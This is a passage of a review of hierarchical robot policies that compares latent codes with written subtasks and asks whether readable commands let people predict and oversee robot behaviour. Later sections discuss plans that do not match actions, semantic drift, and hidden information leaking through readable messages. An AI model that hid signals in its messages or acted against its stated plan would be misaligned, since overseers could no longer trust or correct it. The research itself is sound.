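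Shentu and colleagues first tested LCB on Language Table, a simulated benchmark in which a robot pushes coloured blocks on a table. LCB succeeded 80% of the time on the benchmark's original short commands, and the original worker succeeded 77% of the time.

They then added tasks that needed more reasoning, such as finding the block nearest a corner and pushing it to one of the same shape, or sorting several blocks into a corner. On these tasks, they compared LCB with three managers that sent written commands to the original worker: LLaVA without further training, GPT-4V with detailed prompts and examples, and LLaVA fine-tuned to write exactly the commands the worker knew.

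LCB did better than the first two on both kinds of task. The fine-tuned LLaVA was a much stronger baseline. On the tasks about corners and shapes, it matched a source that always supplied the correct command, and LCB did as well or slightly better. Once the manager wrote commands in the right form, a latent code could improve little.

The small remaining advantage may also come from training rather than from the code, because LCB's training could improve both the manager and the worker, while the fine-tuned LLaVA had to use the original worker unchanged. A fairer test would give both workers the same extra training. LCB's manager could still chat and explain its reasoning, which was a practical advantage over the fine-tuned LLaVA, which could only write commands.

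The second benchmark, CALVIN, tests a simulated arm at a desk with drawers and other objects to operate. Shentu and colleagues trained the systems in three versions of the environment and tested them in a fourth, with instructions that GPT-4 had reworded. The arm had to complete five tasks in a row, and a failure ended the sequence.

| System | Completed the first task | Completed all five | Average number completed |
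|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFlamingo | 62.0% | 4.6% | 1.25 |
| 3D Diffuser Actor | 65.2% | 6.1% | 1.42 |
| LCB | 73.6% | 9.9% | 1.78 |

The average is the sum of the success rates at the five stages. Shentu and colleagues report an average of 0.40 for RoboFlamingo, a flat vision-language-action model, but its success rates add up to about 1.25, the figure in the table.

LCB used 3D Diffuser Actor as its worker, so the last two rows show what the manager added. Both the environment and the wording were new, which makes this a real test of zero-shot generalisation. But LCB had a large language model to interpret the reworded instructions, while 3D Diffuser Actor on its own had only CLIP, which handles unfamiliar phrasing poorly. A manager that translated each instruction back into familiar words might have done just as well, but Shentu and colleagues didn't test one on CALVIN.

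### Slow managers and fast workers

Latent codes are also popular because large models are slow. A robot that waits for a model with billions of parameters before every movement may miss a moving object.

In *HiRT* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a 7-billion-parameter manager occasionally updates a latent code while a much smaller worker responds to new camera images. HiRT chose actions 9.8 times a second, compared with 4.1 for a flat vision-language-action model. In tests with a real arm and target objects moving at about one centimetre per second, HiRT succeeded in 75% of attempts and the flat model in 48%. With unfamiliar objects or scenes, the figures were 70% and 40%.

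When the objects stayed still, HiRT had no advantage, averaging 70.0% against 71.3%. The gain on moving objects therefore probably came from speed. A worker that kept following its last written command could also respond quickly, but the experiment didn't include that design.

Speed alone was not enough. RT-1, a small flat policy that receives an encoded sentence, ran at about 20 actions a second but caught the moving objects only 18% of the time. In simulated kitchens with changed colours, it succeeded in 33% of attempts and HiRT in 76%. HiRT's latent code combines the instruction with information from the manager's camera image, which may explain the difference, but so may HiRT's large pretrained model, which RT-1 lacked.

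A code that includes the image goes out of date. In simulation, HiRT completed 94.2% of familiar tasks when the manager updated the code at every step, but only 63.4% when it updated every six steps. In new scenes, success fell from 76.0% to 52.5%. The worker had already been trained to handle old codes, using ones computed from randomly chosen earlier images, and results were worse without this training. "Pick up the blue block" remains correct while the block moves, so with long delays between updates, a sentence might work better than a code that includes the block's position.

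Humanoid robots use the same division of labour. In NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), the manager runs 10 times a second and the worker produces 120 movements a second. The manager sends the worker a set of vectors from the twelfth layer of its language model. NVIDIA found that using a middle layer gave faster responses and higher success rates than using the last one. The last layer prepares the next word, so this result fits the idea that the form closest to language isn't the most useful for movement. However, NVIDIA did not compare either layer with written subtasks.

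GR00T N1 is also only a partial example of training the two levels together. NVIDIA calls the training end-to-end but kept the manager's language model frozen throughout, so the worker's errors could change other parts of the system, such as the image encoder, but not the layers that interpret the instruction.

Figure's *Helix*, announced in February 2025, passes gradients from the worker back into the manager. The 7-billion-parameter manager produces a single vector seven to nine times a second. The 80-million-parameter worker controls the robot's upper body at 200 actions a second, so it takes about 25 actions per vector. During training, Figure delayed the manager's input to match the delay on the real robot.

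According to Figure, its robots picked up thousands of household items that weren't in the training data. This shows that a latent link can work on unfamiliar objects, but Figure gave no success rate and no comparison with written subtasks, so we can't tell whether the latent link works better. People still gave the robots their tasks in words. For example, when two robots put away groceries together, one was told to hand a bag of cookies to the robot on its right.

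*Fast-in-Slow* goes further and puts the fast system inside the slow one, on the grounds that a separate worker can't make full use of the manager's pretrained knowledge.

### Codes learned from pictures

Like HAMSTER, a system with latent codes can learn from videos that contain no robot commands. One network compresses the change between two frames into a code, and another reconstructs the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. In *GR00T N1*, similar codes corresponded to the same movement, such as moving the right arm to the left, in people and in robots of different shapes. This allowed NVIDIA to train its robot partly on videos of people.

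In *From Pixels to Tokens*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of using such codes, which they call latent actions. All their models had the same vision-language network and component for producing movements, and differed only in what else the network had to learn during training. Three versions learned codes for changes between images, and a fourth learned codes for short sequences of robot movements.

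Each model had to use a real robot arm to pick up and place a mango, a sponge and a bottle. The changed scenes had different distracting objects and a different target layout. Scores are out of 100.

| Additional training | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 17 |
| Match internal features to image codes | 80 | 57 |
| Predict image codes | 83 | 67 |
| Predict image codes, then form a separate representation of the action | 77 | 70 |
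| Predict movement codes | 83 | 50 |

Each score comes from only about 30 attempts, too few to rank the three image methods. But all three scored at least 40 points above the baseline in changed scenes, while scores in familiar scenes hardly differed. Image codes may help because they focus the network on what a movement changes rather than on the background. Movement codes did best on four simulated tasks that included coordinating two arms, succeeding 78.0% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the baseline and 70.5% to 73.8% for the image codes.

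Lin and colleagues also compared codes from a fixed list with continuous vectors, which can express finer distinctions. In simulation, the fixed codes did better for both images (97.1% vs. 94.4%) and movements (95.5% vs. 93.3%). This is evidence that more detail does not by itself improve a message.

The latent actions are mainly a training aid. The component that produces movements receives the network's internal features and the image, not just the chosen code. Lin and colleagues had no version that learned to predict written subtasks, as π0.5 does. Their results show that latent codes can make a robot much more robust to new scenes, but not whether written subtasks would have helped as much.

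The agent in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* also learns its subgoals from demonstrations without recorded actions. It predicts latent representations of how the scene should look at several points between the present and the completed task, then looks for actions that lead through those states. It succeeded on new layouts of the hazardous grid world, so the subgoals carried over to changed environments.

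The same tests included a method that used language more directly, by scoring possible future images on how well they matched the instruction. In the grid world, the best version of this method was 44 percentage points behind latent subgoals, even though it could use a perfect simulator to produce the images. On a tabletop task, the gap was only about 7 points. Latent subgoals did worse than a flat policy that imitated demonstrations when a robot arm had to move a cube over the two longest distances. The flat policy succeeded 45% and 40% of the time, and the planner with latent subgoals 29% and 11%. The planner's model probably had trouble predicting how the gripper would hold the cube.

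### Latent plans that can be turned into words

A latent code can also be trained to hold the meaning of a sentence. *CoT-WAM* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) connects a vision-language manager to a worker that predicts future images and actions. The manager sends the worker eight vectors, and two training exercises shape what they contain.

In the first exercise, the manager has to write out the task or the next subtask using only the eight vectors, not the instruction or the camera image. In the second, the worker has to use the current image and the vectors to predict an image of the scene a short time later. The vectors therefore have to represent both what the robot should do and what the result should look like.

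Zhang, Zuo and colleagues trained CoT-WAM on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, then tested it, without further training, on versions with changed scenes and wording. On one set of changes, LIBERO-Plus, it succeeded 78.6% of the time, compared with 51.5% for Fast-WAM, the system it builds on. On a second set, LIBERO-Pro, CoT-WAM succeeded 49.0% of the time and Fast-WAM 42.4%. π0.5 did better on both, with 85.7% and 53.3%, but it was trained on additional robot data.

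The manager accounts for only part of the gain. When Zhang, Zuo and colleagues replaced it with a fixed encoding of the instruction, success on LIBERO-Plus fell to 68.7%, still 17 points above Fast-WAM. Leaving out the writing exercise lowered success by about 2 points, and leaving out the image exercise at the first stage of training lowered it by almost 5. For these fairly short tasks, then, shaping the message with a picture of the result helped more than shaping it with a sentence.

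The experiments also tested the argument about gradients. CoT-WAM normally trains the manager with the image-predicting part of the worker, then freezes the manager while the worker learns to act. The manager therefore learns from errors in predicted images but not from errors in movement. Training everything together let it learn from both, but the result on LIBERO-Plus was slightly worse, at 76.1%. The manager benefited from feedback, but there was no sign that it needed feedback from the robot's actions.

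The largest difference between latent and written plans appeared on RoboCasa365, where a simulated mobile robot must complete several subtasks in a row. In the middle two rows of this table, a planner chose a subtask for a version of Fast-WAM trained on separate subtasks.

| System | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM, no planner | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Fast-WAM with a vision-language planner | 0.8% | 0.2% |
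| Fast-WAM with a planner that knew the simulator's exact state | 5.6% | 2.7% |
| CoT-WAM | 20.4% | 25.4% |

CoT-WAM did far better than the system with written subtasks. But Fast-WAM usually failed even with a planner that had perfect information (third row), so choosing the right subtask was not the main problem. CoT-WAM was also better at single skills, with a success rate of 29.6% against 16.5% for the ordinary Fast-WAM. The table compares a jointly trained system with one assembled from separate parts, so it can't show how much of the gap is due to replacing words with vectors. Measuring that would require testing written subtasks with a worker trained just as thoroughly.

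Because the manager learned to write subtasks from its vectors, researchers can also decode a latent plan into text. In three example tasks from held-out recordings, the decoded subtasks changed with the scene and matched a valid next step. *ACROSSWAM1.0* (Zhang and Wu, 2026) similarly decodes predicted latent states into images for people to inspect. In both systems, the robot acts on the vectors and can run without the decoded text or images. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues do not report how often the decoded text matches what the robot does next.

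## Does a readable command tell a person what the worker will do?

A person can understand a command perfectly and still be wrong about what the robot does next, because some workers often don't follow the commands they are given.

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often a robot's movements matched its written plan. They tested DeepThinkVLA, a robot policy that writes a short text about the scene and its next step before every ten actions. One network produces both the text and the actions, but the text serves as the manager's command. When the text announced a grasp or a release, the gripper moved in the announced direction 9.0% of the time and in the opposite direction 14.9% of the time. In the other 76.1% of cases, it moved by no more than two millimetres.

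Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, because the text can mention a grasp while the arm is still on its way to the object. The wrong movements are less likely to be harmless. After text about letting go, the gripper closed 23.7% of the time and opened only 8.7%. The policy still completed 79% of its tasks, so a good success rate doesn't show that a person can rely on the text to tell what the gripper will do.

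### How commands and behaviour come apart

A worker sometimes does something other than what the command says. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that had to put alphabet soup and butter in a basket. It correctly wrote that it needed to pick up the soup next, but then grasped the cream cheese. On familiar tasks, its written plans were right every time, and most failures came from the actions.

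A worker can also ignore the command because it has other clues to the task. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested π0.5 as a flat policy, with and without instructions. Without instructions, it still completed 51.7% of the simulated LIBERO tasks, compared with 96.9% with them. Most scenes had appeared in training with only a few tasks, so the picture alone suggested what to do. In the one group where ten different tasks shared a scene, it completed only 10.2% without instructions.

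Workers that also receive the overall task have one more clue about what to do. Chen and colleagues argue in *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* that a worker given only the manager's commands should learn fewer false associations. Withholding the overall task probably helps, but Fang and colleagues' results suggest that it isn't enough, since the worker can still infer the task from the picture.

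*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) suggests why workers follow detailed commands poorly. A robot's movements change throughout a demonstration, but the instruction usually stays the same, so the robot may learn to use language only to identify the task. In live tests, telling robots how to do a task, such as where to grasp an object, generally didn't raise their success rate, and frequent instructions lowered it substantially.

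In other systems, the worker never receives the text that people read. Latent Codes as Bridges writes a sentence for the user, but its worker acts on the vector for the ACT token. The sentence and the vector may usually agree, but nothing in the worker's input ensures that they do.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) points out that text can match the action every time without having caused it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 pictures of roads and tested Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model that writes its reasoning before planning a path. The model's text addressed the hazard properly in 16.9% of cases and its path did in 15.4%, but both did, with the text explaining the path, in only 4.6%. In one case, the model wrote that it would yield to a cyclist, then steered without slowing down.

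Foutter and colleagues' strictest definition of faithfulness requires the observation to affect the action only through the text. This is too strict for most workers, which need the camera to locate objects. A more useful requirement is that the command determines which object the worker picks up, even if it uses the camera to work out how.

### When joint training changes what words mean

A manager and worker that learn together can change the meaning of a command without making it less readable. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) explains this with a small game. The manager sees a shape and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and the worker pushes a button. The shape determines which button earns the reward.

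Let m be the probability that the manager sends the command for the correct button, and w the probability that the worker pushes the button named in the command. The team succeeds if both use the words normally or both reverse them, so its chance of success is

J = mw + (1 − m)(1 − w)

Suppose the worker starts with w = 0.6, so it usually reads the words correctly, but the untrained manager starts with m = 0.3. The slope of J is 2m − 1 = −0.4 for the worker and 2w − 1 = 0.2 for the manager. Training therefore pushes the worker towards the reversed meaning faster than it pushes the manager towards the normal one. Jacob and colleagues prove that whenever m + w starts below 1, the worker ends up reading every command backwards. The team then succeeds every time, so a person couldn't detect the reversal from the reward.

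The proposed remedy is to train one worker with several managers that have different tasks. In the two-task version of the game, the second task reverses which button is correct for each shape. If the two managers start out alike, their initial effects on the worker cancel out. Each manager then adapts to how the worker already interprets the words, which strengthens that interpretation. In this game, a worker that starts with w above 0.5 never drifts.

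Jacob and colleagues also found drift in the strategy game MiniRTS. They trained the manager and worker on human instructions, then rewarded both only for winning. The worker sometimes built spearmen when the manager asked for swordsmen. Spearmen were slightly stronger overall, so this mistake helped the team win.

To measure the drift, they replaced the worker's usual manager with one that had learned only from people and so used words as people do. After the longest training, a worker trained on one version of the game won 86.9% of games with its own manager and 59.2% with the replacement. A worker trained on three versions won 90.6% and 67.2%. The gap between the two workers was about 4 points with their own managers and 8 points with the replacement. The replacement's weaker strategy may explain part of each worker's drop. The worker trained on three versions also had more practice in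 total, because each version came with the same number of games.

Text can sound natural and still lose its intended meaning. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that rewarding agents for fluent language in a translation game reduced drift somewhat but didn't preserve the meaning.

### Extra information in a readable message

A message can keep its ordinary meaning and still carry information that a person can't read. Researchers have studied this problem, called leakage, in concept bottleneck models. These are image classifiers that first estimate labelled concepts, such as whether a bird has a long beak, and then use only those estimates to name the species.

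The estimates are usually probabilities, and their exact values can act as a code that a person wouldn't notice. Suppose the first stage gives "long beak" a probability of 0.9 for gulls and 0.8 for terns. A person reads both as "probably a long beak", but the second stage can learn to use the difference to tell the species apart. Rounding each estimate to yes or no removes this code, but it can also make the classifier less accurate.

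The same thing could happen with a manager's message if it is a vector. Even a vector that stays close to an encoded command, as in Latent Codes as Bridges, can carry information that isn't in the command. A manager that picks one of 500 fixed sentences, as in MiniRTS, sends no decimals that could carry hidden information, but its choice between two sentences with the same meaning still could. For instance, "take the soup" might come to mean approaching from the left, and "grab the soup" from the right.

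The Hanabi agents that used a colour hint to signal a playable card show that reinforcement learning can produce such codes, at least between equal partners. Image classifiers show that leakage is possible, but not how common it is between managers and workers. One way to check for leakage would be to reword each command without changing its meaning. If the worker then behaves differently, either the original wording carried extra information or the worker handles unfamiliar phrases badly. Using rewordings the worker already knows would help separate these explanations.

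### Training the manager to match the worker

In *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, Wulff and colleagues tried to make subtasks and actions match more closely, using a method called Grounded Preference-based Language-action Alignment (GPLA). The manager breaks an instruction such as "put all the blocks in a vertical line" into subtasks, and the worker plans eight steps of movement at a time.

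GPLA first trains a scoring model on human-labelled recordings of a robot pushing blocks. The model turns the picture and movement into one vector and the subtask into another. Training pulls matching pairs together and pushes mismatched ones apart, which is known as contrastive learning. For each movement, it tries to increase

p = exp(s₊/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ)

where s₊ is the cosine similarity between the movement and its correct description, the sum covers all the descriptions in the batch, and τ controls how much differences in similarity matter. With two descriptions that have similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, and τ = 0.5, the correct one gets a p of about 0.77.

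The system then generates several pairs of subtasks and movements for the same scene. The scoring model picks the best and worst pairs, and further training makes the manager more likely to write the better subtask and less likely to write the worse one. Because the worker doesn't change, the manager may learn to give commands that the worker can follow, or just to describe what the worker would have done anyway. Both would help an observer predict the robot's behaviour, but only the first would give the manager more control over it.

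The table compares GPLA with ordinary supervised training, in which the manager imitates human-written subtasks. Movement error is the average difference from the demonstrated movement, and direction is the cosine similarity to it.

| Source of the subtask | Word overlap with human subtask | Similarity in meaning | Movement error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | – | 0.158 | −0.029 |
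| Supervised manager | 0.405 | 0.984 | 0.164 | −0.044 |
| Manager after GPLA | 0.300 | 0.980 | 0.163 | −0.035 |
| Both kinds of training together | 0.308 | 0.980 | 0.163 | −0.042 |

GPLA matched supervised training on movement, but its subtasks shared fewer words with the human ones. Wulff and colleagues see its main advantage as needing fewer human labels, although the scoring model and the manager's initial training both used such labels.

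The movement scores are also a poor test of the method. They hardly changed even when the worker received the correct human subtasks, so better commands can't improve them much. The direction scores were all close to zero, which means the planned movements had almost no consistent relation to the demonstrated ones. The method was meant to make the subtasks a better guide to the robot's own movements, but none of the measures in the table shows whether it did.

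Foutter and colleagues used a similar scoring model to train a driving planner's text and path together. A separate AI judge rated the planner fully consistent in 61.4% of cases, versus 43.4% for a planner trained only for accurate paths. The same judge had labelled the scoring model's training data, so some of this gain may reflect the judge's biases. On the road pictures with added hazards, text and path responded together in 7.6% of cases, or about five of 66 scenes.

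### Testing each level and swapping commands

An overall success rate can't show which level failed. If the manager chooses the right command 95% of the time and the worker carries it out 60% of the time, the system succeeds about 57% of the time. A perfect manager would raise that to only 60%, while a worker that succeeded 90% of the time would raise it to about 86%.

In *APT* (2026), π0.5 failed all 20 trials of a test that joined two tasks in one instruction. In 12 trials it misidentified the task, for example by carrying out the wrong part or switching at the wrong time. In the other eight it had trouble with the object or place named in the instruction. None of the failures was purely physical, such as dropping an object.

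Testing the worker with correct commands is not enough if the scene already suggests the task. A better test keeps the scene the same and swaps the command. Suppose a robot has usually picked up the soup in a particular scene, and researchers give it each of two commands 100 times:

| Command | Picks up soup | Picks up butter | Picks up neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pick up the soup" | 90 | 5 | 5 |
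| "Pick up the butter" | 70 | 20 | 10 |

Tested only on the first command, the worker appears 90% reliable. Swapping the command to butter raises the chance of getting butter by only 15 percentage points, from 5% to 20%. An observer who trusts the commands predicts 110 of the 200 outcomes correctly (55%), while one who always predicts soup gets 160 right (80%).

These figures are invented, but real results can be just as lopsided. When Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 new commands in familiar scenes, it completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the old task from training 60.9% of the time. Removing the old task's object from one set of scenes doubled average success across three policies, from 20% to 40%. These were flat policies, but researchers can run the same test on a worker by replacing the manager's command.

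The behaviour also has to change to match the new command. Karnik and colleagues replaced DeepThinkVLA's text in 100 episodes. The robot succeeded in 86% with its own text, 91% with the stated action reversed, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. These differences could all be due to chance. Reversing the stated action changed 18.8% of the gripper commands in the affected runs, but gibberish changed 22.2%, so the text was affecting the robot, but not through its meaning.

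The instruction was still correct in that test, so the robot could work out its task without the text. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the same policy with a wrong instruction in scenes that allowed several tasks. Giving it the correct text raised its success rate by 47.8 percentage points, but the rate remained 38.0 points below normal.

### Can people predict the next action?

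The most direct test is to ask people what a robot will do. In *Are We On The Same Page?* (Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama, 2020), online participants imagined being trapped in an office building after an earthquake. A robot guided them out and explained why its route differed from the one they expected. After each explanation, participants had to work out the robot's next action.

The hierarchical explanations started with a general cause, such as a power cut, and added details, such as a locked door, only where necessary. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama compared them with two earlier methods. One gave all the details in an order meant to be easy to follow, and the other gave them gradually while the robot carried out its plan.

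| Explanation | Correct predictions | Actions questioned | Explanations per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 94.4% | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Spread through the plan | 86.6% | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| All details in order | 77.5% | 7.2 | 9.0 |

The researchers had inserted three random actions among the 36, so the number of actions questioned by people who received hierarchical explanations was about right. These people also reported the lowest mental demand. But they received fewer than half as many explanations, which may account for some of the benefit. The study was also small, with 54 usable responses.

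More importantly, the robot followed a symbolic plan whose steps always had their stated effects. The study shows that people can use a hierarchy to understand a plan, but it doesn't test whether they can predict what a neural worker will do when it may not follow its manager's commands. HA²'s higher ratings for understandability aren't evidence of this either, because players never saw its subtasks.

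A suitable experiment would show one group the scene and the manager's command, show another group only the scene, and ask both to predict what the worker will do. The difference in their accuracy would measure how much the command helps. The experiment should include unusual commands, because in the soup example both groups would predict well as long as the manager kept asking for soup.

### What readable commands add to oversight

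Saulières classifies hierarchical policies as "inherently understandable", meaning that their form explains each decision. This only partly fits a system with two neural networks. The command shows which subtask the manager chose, but not why the manager chose it or how the worker will move to carry it out.

People can still check a readable command before the robot moves and stop it if it is obviously wrong. A record of past commands helps them work out which level caused a failure. They can also replace a command, as RT-H's operators did, but this works only if the worker responds to the new one.

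Karnik and colleagues showed how much that condition matters by automatically correcting the text of two systems. A separate model estimated whether each unfinished text would be correct and steered the choice of words when an error seemed likely. For Alpamayo 1.5, the share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions in 300 difficult simulated drives fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. For DeepThinkVLA, the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task success stayed at about 78%. The corrections turned 68 failures into successes but also turned 77 successes into failures.

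An overseer can also check the planned action against the text. Wu and colleagues had a robot policy propose up to ten sequences of actions for each written step, predicted the result of each in a simulator, and used a vision-language model to find a result that matched the text. In tests with a new camera angle and background, this raised success to 45%, more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. To predict results, a real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings. The check also can't help if none of the proposed sequences does what the text describes.
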